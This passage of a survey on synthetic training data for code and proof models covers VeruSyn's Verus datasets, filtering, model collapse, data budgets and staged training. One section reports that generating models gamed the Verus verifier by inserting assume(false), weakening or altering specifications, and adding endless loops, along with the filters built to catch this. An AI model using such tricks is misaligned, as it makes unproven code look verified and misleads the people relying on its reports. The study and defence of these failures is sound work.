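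The other method started from the official Verus tutorial. Experts wrote close to 1,000 seed programs, each demonstrating one point from the tutorial, and the model wrote 2,000 programs for each seed with the relevant passage in its prompt. The team then checked which features of Verus were still rare, asked the experts for more seeds, and had the model write 4,000 programs per seed. Judging from the totals, the experts wrote roughly 1,450 seeds, so the millions of programs were generated from a hand-crafted dataset of ordinary size.

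The team ran both methods, trained a new generator on the results, and ran them again. These are the counts, in millions of programs:

| | Self-synthesis, round 1 | Tutorial, round 1 | Self-synthesis, round 2 | Tutorial, round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 6.4 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 5.8 | 43.2 |
| Left after removing near-copies | 4.2 | 1.6 | 6.3 | 2.6 | 14.7 |
| Verified, some after one repair | 1.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
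| Verified by a newer version of Verus | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 6.9 |

In the second round of self-synthesis, more than three-quarters of the programs were near-copies. But the model had become much better at proofs, and Verus accepted 84% of the remaining programs, up from 24% in the first round.

These 6.9 million programs are Part 1 of the dataset. Part 2 has only 4,557 records of a coding agent at work. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, received Rust programs without their proofs and could run Verus without limit. Whenever it succeeded, the team saved its reasoning, its edits and the error messages as one long training example, and also saved the individual repairs as shorter ones. About 70% of the records came from programs in Part 1. The other 1,386 came from 289 real tasks in three of the eight systems in VeruSAGE-Bench.

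In one record, the agent finds that Verus can't prove two properties of how an operating system walks through a page table. It adds 85 lines of proof and runs into a new error before Verus accepts the file in the sixth round.

The published data have had other uses. For example, *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation* (2026) uses them as repair examples for a model that translates C into Rust.

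### Proofs that pass and prove nothing

All three pipelines rely on Verus to separate good proofs from bad, and models learn to get past it. A common shortcut is `assume`, a statement that Verus accepts without proof. Developers use it to set aside one part of a proof while they work on the rest. Anything follows from a false statement, so a single `assume(false)` makes every later claim in the function pass.

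Aggarwal and colleagues tested their pipeline without filters on 100 Dafny programs. At first, one translation contained `assume(false)`. Verus accepted it, so it went into the pool of examples for later prompts, and soon the model used `assume(false)` everywhere. After the statement was banned, the model instead wrote specifications with small gaps or used obscure settings that permit endless loops.

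The finished pipeline therefore has three filters. A list of forbidden statements catches the crude cases. A model compares each translation with its Dafny original and rejects it if the specification no longer matches. Another model tries to satisfy the specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty list. If Verus accepts that program, the specification is too weak and the pipeline discards the translation.

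The VeruSyn team found that small fine-tuned models were especially prone to cheating, most often by changing the specification. For example, deleting the word `ensures` turns a function's guarantees into conditions on its input, leaving nothing to prove. The team's checker rejects any output that changes a function's specification or adds new assumptions.

Another trick was to put an endless loop just before the function returned its result. Older versions of Verus accepted this because a function that never returns can't return a wrong answer. Newer versions require every loop to have a `decreases` clause, which names a quantity that shrinks on each pass. The team had to update its whole dataset for this rule and other changes, and lost about 800,000 programs in the process.

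These checks compare a program with an earlier version of itself, so they can't detect a specification that was weak from the start. In self-synthesis, the model writes the specification as well as the proof. SAFE's completeness score would help detect weak specifications, but VeruSyn checked its 6.9 million programs only for duplicates, errors and cheating. Some of those programs probably have verified proofs of specifications that require very little of the code.

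### One base model, three datasets

The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a code model with 32 billion weights, on each of the three datasets. The main test was 560 tasks from VeruSAGE-Bench, all from systems not used in Part 2. Each model had 100 attempts at each task, and a task counted as solved if Verus accepted at least one proof. This rule is reasonable for proofs because Verus checks each attempt automatically. The team also tested the models on the small algorithms in VerusBench.

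| Fine-tuning data | Verified programs | System tasks, 100 attempts | Small tasks, 1 attempt | Small tasks, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10% | 0% | 3% |
| AlphaVerus | 247 | 11% | 0% | 22% |
| SAFE | about 10,000 | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| VeruSyn | 6.9 million, plus 4,557 agent records | 39% | 18% | 75% |

Fine-tuning on the SAFE data raised the model's score on the small tasks from 3% to 65%, which would normally count as excellent generalisation. But the same model solved roughly 20 fewer of the 560 system tasks than it had before fine-tuning. SAFE, AlphaVerus and VeruSyn are all synthetic, and Verus had accepted the programs in all three, so the difference in results doesn't come from human versus machine-made data.

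The system scores are a little low for every model because the team counted as failures 47 tasks that were too long for the Qwen model to read. Of these, 44 belong to a single project, a controller for the Kubernetes server software, which has only 63 tasks.

Leakage doesn't seem to explain the VeruSyn result. The best evidence comes from Atmosphere, an operating system whose code wasn't public until November 2025, long after Qwen2.5-Coder's release. On its 157 tasks, the model solved 4% without fine-tuning, 3% after fine-tuning on the SAFE data and 25% after fine-tuning on the VeruSyn data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 24% under the same conditions. The paper attributes the page-table record to Node Replication, one of the test systems, but this is more likely a labelling mistake than a leak, because page tables are the subject of NRKernel, one of the three training systems.

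### Counting the features in each dataset

To compare the datasets with real proofs, the team made a list of 20 keywords that stand for the main ideas in the Verus tutorial, such as `invariant`, `forall` and `choose`. It then counted how many of them appeared in at least 0.5% of the programs in each collection:

| Collection | Keywords in at least 0.5% of programs |
|---|---|
| SAFE | 4 |
| AlphaVerus | 5 |
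| VeruSyn, Part 1 | 12 |
| VeruSyn, Part 2 | 15 |
| VeruSAGE-Bench (real systems) | 16 |

Loop invariants appear in 46% of the SAFE programs and 79% of the AlphaVerus programs, but in fewer than 10% of the real tasks. Poesia and colleagues note that the SAFE data contain no lemmas.

SAFE's data lacked lemmas because its functions came from short exercises, which rarely need them. A hundred times as many exercises would probably have left much the same gap. Chance can easily leave a rare feature out of a set of 200 functions, but it can't be the reason here, because 10,000 random draws from real proofs would almost certainly include lemmas.

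The 0.5% threshold makes Part 1 look narrower than it is. All 20 keywords appear in Part 1, and the rarest is in 8,611 programs. That is about 0.12% of the total, but almost as many as SAFE verified altogether.

Keywords are a crude measure, and Poesia and colleagues offer a useful check on them. They drew larger and larger samples from each dataset and tracked how fast the variety grew, the way ecologists estimate species diversity in a region. New forms of annotation kept appearing in VeruSyn up to its last program. But new loop structures stopped appearing early, and VeruSyn's loops were less varied in structure than those in SAFE, the much smaller dataset it grew from.

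They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on SAFE and tested it on VerusBench. It solved 41% of the problems on the first attempt, but its score stopped rising at 51% after 16 attempts. The same model trained on their own synthetic programs solved 43% on the first attempt and 59% within 32 attempts.

### What the millions of programs contributed

If missing features were the whole explanation, Part 1 should have fixed most of the problem, since it contains every feature on the list. It didn't. The VeruSyn team trained separate models on different portions of the data:

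| Fine-tuning data | System tasks, 100 attempts | Small tasks, 1 attempt | Small tasks, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-synthesis only (round 1, 0.9 million) | 11% | 37% | 71% |
| Tutorial programs only (1.1 million) | 13% | 13% | 59% |
| All of Part 1 | 15% | 57% | 79% |
| Part 2 only (4,557 records) | 35% | 18% | 47% |
| Part 1, then Part 2 | 39% | 18% | 75% |

The tutorial programs, which the team made to cover the features, raised the system score only from 10% to 13%. All 6.9 million programs together brought it to 15%, while a few thousand agent records brought it to 35%.

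An experiment in the appendix of *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* supports the same point more strongly. The team trained models on all of Part 1 and on subsets of 0.5% to 10%. On system tasks, the models scored between 12% and 18% regardless of the amount. Adding Part 2 raised the scores to between 35% and 40%, and the amount of Part 1 used beforehand again made little difference. On these tasks, about 35,000 programs from Part 1 therefore worked roughly as well as all 6.9 million. On small tasks, more of Part 1 did help, but the gains mostly stopped between 350,000 and 700,000 programs.

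The agent records differ from Part 1 in several ways at once. Nearly a third come from real systems, they show long stretches of reasoning, and they include the agent's mistakes and how it fixed them. The experiments don't separate these differences, so it is hard to say which made the records so valuable. The source of the records also matters. When o4-mini, a weaker model from OpenAI, produced them instead of Sonnet 4.5, the final score on system tasks was 15%, the same as Part 1 achieves without any records. That may be partly because o4-mini solves fewer tasks and so probably left fewer successful records to train on.

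Training data therefore has to cover more than language features. The SAFE and AlphaVerus programs average about 40 lines, while the real tasks average about 950. A model trained on thousands of lemmas in short programs may never have had to find the relevant lemma among hundreds of lines of specification.

Part 2 also did some harm, cutting the single-attempt score on the small tasks from 57% to 18%. With 100 attempts, the score fell only from 79% to 75%, so the model could still find most of the proofs but needed many more tries. The team argues that the score with 100 attempts is more useful because Verus never accepts a wrong proof. That is fair for a job that runs overnight, but less so for a programmer waiting for a proof. On system tasks, the finished model solved 7% on the first attempt, 20% within five and 39% within 100, compared with 26%, 36% and 46% for Sonnet 4.5.

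### How it compares with models nobody fine-tuned

The fine-tuned model's main advantage is its low price. A hundred attempts cost $0.17 per task, compared with $8.04 for Sonnet 4.5. With five rounds of repair added, the small model solved 49% of the system tasks at $0.61 each, while Sonnet 4.5 solved 54% at $39.24 each.

Sonnet 4.5 does much better, though, as an agent that runs Verus itself and responds to the errors. Yang and colleagues found that this agent solved 81% of all 849 tasks for about $5.60 each. GPT-5, with an agent built for Verus, solved 56% for $0.52 each. The 849 tasks include the 289 that the VeruSyn team had used for training, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that the fine-tuned model's cost advantage is much smaller than fifty to one. The VeruSyn team left agents for future work because a small model would probably need more training to use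 the tools.

The file for each of these tasks keeps the statements of the lemmas used in the human-written proof, so the model doesn't have to work out how to divide up the proof. When Yang and colleagues deleted the lemmas from the 460 tasks that had them, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell only from 92% to 87%, but its average cost rose about fourfold, to $52 per task. On the Kubernetes controller, it solved 41%.

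*SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a graded test. It used six verified projects to build series of tasks that begin with one missing lemma and remove more of the human proof at each level, until only the function and its specification remain. GPT-6 Sol completed the last level in 52 of 60 series. It failed mostly in the longest series, which contain most of the levels, so it reliably solved only 35% of the levels overall. When it succeeded, it rarely recreated the missing lemmas and usually divided the proof in its own way. VeruSyn's results all come from tasks where a person had already divided the proof, so they don't show whether a small fine-tuned model could do that too.

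## When does synthetic data fail to help?

On real systems, about 35,000 of VeruSyn's verified programs helped as much as all 6.9 million. In other studies, extra synthetic examples made models worse. Synthetic examples may repeat one generator's patterns, contain wrong answers or leave out hard cases. These faults do more harm as synthetic examples come to outnumber real ones, and the most harm when models train repeatedly on their own output.

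### Learning the generator's habits

A model that writes thousands of examples tends to reuse the same themes, phrases and ways of solving a problem, much like the author who converts every integer to a string of digits. A student model trained on its output learns these habits along with the task.

Generating synthetic data with several models should make the patterns of any one model less common in the data. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* with about 15,000 questions that people had already answered. They had a single Llama 3.1 model answer the questions for one version of the dataset, and four models from different developers answer them for another. The synthetic answers were about three times as long as the human ones and less varied in wording.

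Schaffelder and Gatt then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion weights and measured how well they predicted human answers missing from the training data. Models trained on several generators did better than the original models and those trained on one generator. But their answers became only slightly more varied. The original 8-billion-weight model had a perplexity of 1.30 on its own answers, 1.26 on those of a version fine-tuned on one generator, 1.38 on those of a version fine-tuned on four, and 2.68 on those of a version fine-tuned on the human answers.

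With a single generator, the smaller model trained on its own answers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of self-training from the effect of having only one generator. Schaffelder and Gatt also acknowledge that four generators bring four styles, which makes it hard to attribute the results to diversity alone. They didn't measure whether the answers were correct.

The evidence for code is weaker. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on 70,000 synthetic programs at a time, plus 70,000 public examples from programming contests. Language models also wrote the tests used to select the synthetic programs. When three models wrote the tests instead of one, pass@1 rose by 3 points in C++ and 1 point in Java, but it fell by 1 point in Python and barely changed in JavaScript.

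### Correct examples that teach badly

Conventional programs also produce output with recurring patterns. UAutomizer, an automatic verifier for C programs, finds its own loop invariants, so it can supply training data that is correct by construction. *Not All Invariants Are Equal* (Pinto, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which x starts at 0 and y at 100. Each pass of the loop adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y, until y is zero or less. The goal is to prove that x then exceeds y.

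UAutomizer's invariant for this loop is a list of 21 cases, such as "x is at least 36 and y is at least 36", and takes up 603 characters. A much shorter one also works:

5x + 3y = 300

The invariant holds at the start, and each pass adds 15 to the left side and subtracts 15 from it. When the loop ends, y is at most 0, so 5x is at least 300 and x is at least 60. A student can reuse this idea in other loops, but it learns very little from a list of 21 cases from one loop.

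Pinto and colleagues built a pipeline to shorten the long invariants. Fixed rules first remove clutter such as unnecessary brackets and conditions that are always true. A large language model then suggests four simpler versions of each invariant, and UAutomizer checks that each version is correct and sufficient to prove the goal. This produced 7,284 examples. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models wrote a correct invariant for 123 hard problems, each of which takes UAutomizer at least 15 seconds on its own.

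| Model | Before fine-tuning | Raw invariants | Clutter removed | Simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.5% | 18.7% | 23.3% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.8% | 29.3% | 33.1% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.8% | 29.9% | 30.1% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9% | 31.2% | 36.3% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.4% | 17.1% | 24.9% | 31.4% |

Pinto and colleagues cite earlier work in which raw verifier output did not help on hard problems. In their own experiments, raw invariants helped three of the five models and hurt the other two. On easier problems, raw invariants lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 42.3% to 26.9% but more than doubled Llama's. Fully curated data worked better than raw data for every model but still didn't help the smallest one. It is hard to say which part of the curation mattered most, because the last step shortened the invariants, selected the useful ones and added alternatives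 at the same time.

### Wrong answers that no checker catches

Pinto and colleagues had a verifier, but most developers must rely on tests, often written by the same kind of model that wrote the solutions. When Gureja and colleagues had programmers review the synthetic tests for 300 Python problems, the reviewers judged only 21% of the test sets correct and complete. They judged another 54% correct but incomplete, so wrong programs could pass. The synthetic tests also rejected good programs. Of the solutions that failed them, 49% passed tests written by the junior reviewers.

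Gureja and colleagues measured the harm from wrong solutions using 41,000 problems, each with one passing and one failing solution. The model trained on the passing solutions scored 3 points higher than the one trained on the failing solutions. The gap is surprisingly small, given that the failing solutions passed only 5% of their tests on average. Perhaps models can learn a good deal of syntax and format even from broken programs.

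Human-written tests can also reject good work. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined tasks from real software projects that a model never solved in many attempts, and found that most had tests that reject correct fixes. In one case, the test required a second function that the task description never mentioned, so 30 of 40 training attempts earned no reward despite doing what the description asked.

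When the right answer is unknown, *rStar-Coder* (2025) runs 16 candidate solutions on the same inputs and, if most of them give identical outputs, accepts those outputs as correct. This works because wrong programs usually fail in different ways. It fails when the candidates share the same error, which is quite likely in a niche language. If 16 programs all used the faulty FORM loop that Chargeishvili found, they would all return x⁵, and the method would accept it as correct.

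Better tests seem to help more than more tests do. Gureja and colleagues first had a model write tests from the problem description alone. When they also showed it a candidate solution and asked for edge cases, the resulting training data raised the student's score by 3 points.

### Checks that keep the easy examples

Voting also favours easy problems. If each of 16 independent attempts has a 70% chance of being right, at least nine will be right about 93% of the time. If the chance is 30%, that happens less than 3% of the time. A generator that solves a hard problem only occasionally will therefore contribute almost no examples of it. Stricter testing can have the same effect. When Gureja and colleagues required programs to pass two tests instead of one, the student improved by 3 points, but its score fell with three or four tests because the extra tests removed harder problems disproportionately.

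The researchers tested the value of hard problems directly by fixing the mix of difficulty levels. A training set with 40% hard and 20% easy problems gave a score 6 points higher than one with those shares reversed. To find enough hard examples, they had to accept solutions that passed only 60% of their tests. This suggests that an imperfect solution to a hard problem can be more useful than a perfect solution to an easy one. Accepting partial passes only worked with good tests. With the basic tests, it lowered the score on a difficult benchmark by half a point.

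A bias toward easy problems can build up when a model generates its own training data. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) showed that a model's self-generated mathematics data had a smaller share of hard problems than the original set. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) found a more extreme shift in models that handle both images and text. The original data was balanced across five difficulty levels, but 51.1% of the self-generated data was at the easiest level and almost none was at the hardest. Over repeated rounds, problems the model had already mastered made up a growing share of the training set.

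Filtering can also do as much harm as good. In *Synthesizing File-Level Data for Unit Test Generation with Chain-of-Thoughts via Self-Debugging* (2026), removing examples based on faulty code made the training set cleaner but smaller and less varied, and significantly improved only one measure.

Aiming new examples at the student's weaknesses, as Song and colleagues did, can counter the bias. Kessler, Xia and colleagues did this in rounds in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025). In each round, they picked the 1,000 seed problems on which the student was least sure of its own answers, had a larger model write a new problem from each, and retrained the student on all the data so far. With randomly chosen seeds, the student needed between 33% and 100% more data to match the best selection method. Having a large model judge the student's answers was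 more expensive and no better. All four tests covered mathematics or logic, so the approach still needs testing on code.

### Replacing real examples and adding to them

Even varied and correct synthetic examples can differ from the real task, and the difference matters more as their share of the training data grows. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured this in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, using models with 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion weights on two tasks: answering questions about long texts and completing short stories.

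They first kept the training set at about 22,000 questions or 20,000 stories and replaced some of the real examples with generated ones. For both tasks and all three models, test loss rose even when only 10% of the examples were synthetic, and it rose further as that share increased.

Then they added generated examples to a small real set of either 2,204 questions or 2,000 stories. On the questions, test loss fell as they added more, although the 1-billion-weight model got worse again once about 80% of the data was synthetic. On the stories, the added examples made the models steadily worse.

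A simple calculation explains how all these results can be true. Imagine using examples to estimate a single number. Each real example is off by a random amount with variance 1. Each synthetic example is off by a similar random amount plus a constant error b, which comes from the generator. Averaging n real examples and m synthetic ones gives an expected squared error of:

1/(n + m) + (b · m/(n + m))²

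The random part, 1/(n + m), shrinks as the total grows, while the generator's part grows with the synthetic share.

| Training examples | Error if b = 0.1 | Error if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 900 real, 100 synthetic | 0.0011 | 0.0035 |
| 1,000 real, 9,000 synthetic | 0.0082 | 0.20 |
| 20 real | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 20 real, 180 synthetic | 0.013 | 0.21 |

Replacing real examples with synthetic ones always increases the error here, because the total number of examples stays the same and the generator adds its own error. Adding synthetic examples to a small real set can reduce the error a lot if the generator is close to the real task. Adding them does harm if the generator is far from the task or if there are already plenty of real examples.

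Both tasks fit this pattern. Zhu and colleagues measured the distance between the real and generated data with KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. It was about 0.01 for the questions and between 2.5 and 3 for the stories. The generated stories were more varied than the real ones, but not in the ways that real stories vary.

These results probably exaggerate the harm for code. Zhu and colleagues measured only loss on human-written text, which can rise while a model's answers stay good. Gureja and colleagues trained models on either human-written or synthetic solutions to the same programming problems, and the models scored within about one point of each other on pass@1. Since only the solutions differed, this comparison provides little evidence about generators that also write the problems.

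### Training on your own output

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline that occurs as successive generations of models train on more and more synthetic data. In its account, the first model trains on real data, and each later model trains on the output of the one before. A rare feature can easily be missing from one model's output, just as it can from a small hand-crafted dataset, and later models then cannot recover it. Errors also accumulate, because each model learns its predecessor's mistakes as if they were correct.

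Zhu and colleagues credit Ilia Shumailov's team with first observing model collapse, in a 2023 experiment where each model's output completely replaced the previous training set. In the main reply, from 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models avoid collapse if developers keep the real data and add each generation's output to it. The same year, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues argued that collapse can occur even when only 1% of the training data is synthetic.

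Later theory has mostly supported keeping the real data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, in a simple statistical model, collapse is inevitable when synthetic data fully replaces real data, and that even 1% of real data changes the outcome. This is compatible with Dohmatob's result because the two use "collapse" differently. The theorem concerns whether a model's errors stay bounded over many generations. Even when they do, extra data can stop improving the model, which was Dohmatob's concern. Schaffelder and Gatt also complain that researchers define the term inconsistently.

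The other reply is to check the synthetic data. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of a matrix, then trained new models on its answers for other matrices. Even with 10 million unchecked answers, a new model was worse than the original. When the researchers kept only the correct answers, accuracy nearly doubled.

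The check doesn't have to be perfect. For a task with two possible answers and unlimited data, Feng and colleagues proved that training succeeds as long as the generator's error rate stays below:

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Here φ is the chance that the checker keeps a correct example, and ψ is the chance that it keeps a wrong one. If the checker keeps 80% of the correct examples and 20% of the wrong ones, p* is 1/1.25, or 0.8, so the generator could be wrong almost four times out of five. In effect, correct examples must outnumber wrong ones after checking.

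A stronger model isn't necessarily better at checking synthetic data. When Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 write news summaries, using the more capable Llama 3 to select the best ones worked about as well as picking at random.

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a simple linear model, repeated rounds of checking and retraining move the student towards whatever the checker believes. Suppose the right answer is 10, the checker's belief is centred on 10.5 and the student starts at 13. If each round closes a fifth of the gap between the student and the checker's belief, the student reaches about 11.3 after five rounds and settles at 10.5. Its error falls from 3 to 0.5, but a student that started at 10.2 would get worse, with its error rising from 0.2 to 0.5.

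In their experiments, when the researchers kept only a small language model's best news summaries for training, the model likewise improved for several rounds and then levelled off. Without selection, its score fluctuated around the starting point, so unfiltered synthetic data doesn't always cause collapse. The researchers picked the best summaries by comparing them with human-written ones, which a developer short of data wouldn't have.

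A proof verifier is a much better checker than most, but it can still accept proofs that don't prove the intended property, as Verus did with `assume(false)`. When it does, repeated training will produce more of them. It also doesn't check for variety, so VeruSyn needed a separate filter for near-copies.

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites more recent experiments in which a checked subset of synthetic data beat a full human-written dataset. Other researchers have worked out the best weights for mixing real and synthetic examples, or have trained on the synthetic examples first.

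### What the same money buys

Synthetic examples are far cheaper than human ones, so comparing equal numbers of each can be misleading. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) instead compared equal budgets for preference examples, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label for the better one. It estimated that a human-labelled example costs $1.30 and a synthetic one between one and two cents. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) had earlier estimated $0.50 to $1.00 for a person and at most a cent for a language model.

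Banerjee and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion weights to give helpful answers and summarise posts, then measured how often another model preferred their output to a reference answer. With synthetic data, most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars spent on it. After that, scores levelled off or fell, and one model's win rate on the helpfulness task dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000. Human data caught up on helpfulness only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models, and it never caught up on summaries.

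The summary results for Qwen2.5-7B show what a small human-made dataset can do to a model that already has some ability:

| Human-labelled examples | Cost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

The model needed about 6,000 examples just to get back to where it started.

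Splitting the $13,000 between the two kinds of data did no better than spending it all on the better kind. The comparison may somewhat favour synthetic data, since Schaffelder and Gatt found that language models used as judges strongly preferred model-written summaries to human-written ones. Banerjee and colleagues did check their judge against two people, who agreed with it about as often as with each other, but on only 50 comparisons per task.

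Their price for human work comes from crowd workers, and writing code in a niche language costs much more. If an expert earns $60 an hour and takes half an hour to write and test each function, 200 functions cost $6,000. Synthetic code can be expensive too. Yang and colleagues paid about $5.60 per task for their Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent. At that rate, VeruSyn's 4,557 agent records would have cost around $25,000, although most came from shorter programs and were probably cheaper.

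## Does it help to train in stages?

A developer with 200 hand-written functions and 5,000 synthetic ones can train a model on the synthetic functions first and finish on the hand-written ones. The data is the same as if the two sets were mixed, but the last training steps use the better examples. This is one form of staged training, in which a model trains in phases, on different data or with different objectives, and ends with the target task.

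Developers commonly use three orders:

- Language first, task second. The model reads ordinary code in the programming language, then trains on examples of the task. Plain code is usually easier to find than worked examples, so the model can learn syntax and library names from it, and the scarce examples only have to teach the task.
- Synthetic data first, real data second. The synthetic examples give the model broad practice, and the real ones then correct some of the habits it picked up from the generator.
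- Supervised fine-tuning first, reinforcement learning second. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model did in its successful attempts, so it needs some successes to work with. SFT teaches enough of the language to produce them.

A model trained in stages usually beats its base model, but that shows only that the training was useful. To show that the staging itself helped, researchers have to train another model on the same data in a single stage. Only two of the studies below did this, and both concern synthetic and real examples. A 2024 experiment on reinforcement learning came close to making this comparison. The teams that built the Julia, Triton and C-to-Rust models did not publish one.

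### Synthetic examples first, human examples last

In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (June 2026), Liu, Ma and colleagues tested the order of the training stages. They used three tasks with about 1,000 human-made examples each: translating between Assamese and English, summarising conversations, and answering grade-school science questions.

Liu and colleagues used distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher's probabilities as well as its text. Suppose the teacher assigns the variable name `total` a probability of 0.6 and `result` 0.3. Ordinary fine-tuning on a function that uses `total` pushes the student towards a probability of 1 for that name. Distillation pushes it towards 0.6 and 0.3, so the student learns that either name is acceptable. This should help with small datasets, where a model can easily memorise one author's wording.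 Half of the weight in their loss went to text that the student itself had generated.

The teacher was a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which the researchers fine-tuned on the human examples for each task. It then answered 100,000 synthetic inputs per task. The researchers trained students of three sizes in four ways:

| Task | Student's weights | Human examples, SFT | Human examples, distillation | Human and synthetic, mixed | Synthetic, then human |
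|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1 billion | 68.00 | 69.87 | 78.13 | 78.65 |
| Translation | 3 billion | 78.91 | 79.39 | 82.41 | 82.67 |
| Translation | 8 billion | 82.87 | 83.10 | 83.15 | 83.63 |
| Summaries | 1 billion | 37.03 | 38.63 | 40.48 | 42.84 |
| Summaries | 3 billion | 40.98 | 41.37 | 42.17 | 44.02 |
| Summaries | 8 billion | 41.57 | 42.41 | 43.40 | 44.29 |
| Science questions | 1 billion | 26.71 | 38.05 | 70.22 | 70.31 |
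| Science questions | 3 billion | 64.25 | 68.69 | 80.22 | 80.46 |
| Science questions | 8 billion | 77.99 | 77.05 | 85.35 | 85.67 |

The translation score is an automatic measure of quality, the summary score is an automatic measure of overlap with a human summary, and the science score is the percentage of correct answers.

The last two columns use the same examples, and two-stage training scored higher in all nine rows, but by only 0.8 points on average. On the science questions, the smallest student gained 32 points from adding synthetic data and another 0.09 from training in stages, which is less than one question in a test of 672. Nearly all the benefit came from adding the synthetic data, and most of it came early, since the gains slowed well before the synthetic set reached 100,000 examples.

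The advantage of staging was largest on summaries, at 0.9 to 2.4 points. This may be because summaries score higher when they resemble human ones, and a model that trains on human summaries last will probably pick up their style.

Even these small gains may not come from the order of training, because the mixed models used distillation throughout, while the two-stage models used ordinary SFT on the synthetic answers and distillation only on the human examples. With the published settings of two epochs in batches of 128, the human stage would also be very short, at about 16 steps after more than 1,500 on synthetic data. A longer human stage might have helped more, though with 1,000 examples it might also have caused overfitting. Another option would be to repeat the human examples within the mixture, where they made up only 1% of the data.

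In the same study, Liu and colleagues made a second comparison between staged and direct training. Using between 10,000 and 939,000 general instructions, they either distilled the teacher directly into the 8-billion-weight base model or fine-tuned the student on the same data first. Fine-tuning first gave better results at most dataset sizes, but the difference almost disappeared with the full dataset. The students that were fine-tuned first also trained for longer, so again the order may not explain all of the improvement.

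### Why the last examples count most

In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, Li and Zou (2026) worked out why the order could matter in a much simpler setting than a language model. Their model is a linear formula that learns from examples one at a time, using each once. The synthetic examples have realistic inputs, but their answers come from a slightly wrong rule.

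Suppose a model has to learn a single number, and the right value is 50. The model starts at 0, and the synthetic examples are centred on 60. If it trains on an even mixture of real and synthetic examples, it settles around 55, however many examples it gets. As in the earlier calculation about mixing the two, the squared error that remains is proportional to p² · δ², where p is the synthetic share and δ is the distance between the synthetic value and the right one.

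Suppose the model trains first on synthetic examples, which take it to about 60, and then on real ones, each of which closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the correct value of 50. After 20 real examples, 12% of the gap is left (0.9²⁰), so the model is at about 51.2. A model that started from 0 and trained on the same 20 real examples would be at 43.9. The synthetic stage gives the model a better starting point, and no later synthetic examples pull it back towards 60. With enough real examples, the error approaches zero.

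Li and Zou give an exact formula for this one-number case. It compares the expected error after two-stage training with the error after training on the real examples alone:

error(two stages) − error(real only) = ½ · S² · [δ² + σ²/M − d²]

S is the share of the starting gap that remains after training on the real examples, which is 0.12 in this example. M is the number of synthetic examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise in their answers. The last term, d, is the distance between the model's original starting point and the right value, which is 50 here. Two-stage training is better when the bracket is negative, which means the synthetic examples have brought the model closer to the right value than it was originally.

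More synthetic examples reduce the effect of noise (σ) but not the generator's error (δ). If σ is 100 and δ is 10, five synthetic examples are enough to help. It takes 22 if δ is 45 and 102 if δ is 49. If δ is 50 or more, no number of synthetic examples is enough.

Poor synthetic data therefore does harm even if the model trains on real data afterwards. If the synthetic examples are centred on 110, the model starts its real training 60 away from the right value. After 20 real examples, it is still off by 7.3, while a model that skipped the synthetic stage is off by 6.1. More real data shrinks this harm and the benefit of good synthetic data at the same rate, because S² multiplies the whole bracket. The synthetic stage thus matters most to a developer with very few real examples.

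Simulations with 5,000 parameters gave similar results. Mixed training levelled off at an error roughly proportional to p², while two-stage training kept improving with more data, up to 50,000 examples. When the amount of real data was fixed, adding good synthetic examples lowered the final error, but adding poor ones eventually raised it. Mixing hurt larger models more because they had more capacity to fit the synthetic rule's mistakes. Li and Zou report the same broad pattern for a small image classifier and for a language model.

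When a model has many parameters to learn, real examples correct some quickly and barely affect others. The synthetic stage helps most when it improves the parameters that the real data can't fix. Something similar probably happens with code. Training on two hundred hand-written functions could quickly remove a bad habit that shows up in every function, such as a stock opening line, but it would do little to correct a misunderstanding of a rare feature that appears in at most one of them.

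The theory fits small hand-crafted datasets only loosely. Li and Zou's model uses each example once, while a developer with 200 functions will train on them for several epochs. The final stage is then ordinary fine-tuning on a small dataset, which can overfit. The result that the error disappears also requires the real data to keep growing along with the synthetic data. A developer with only 200 functions can count on just the better starting point, and only if the synthetic data is good enough.

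### Why reinforcement learning needs a head start

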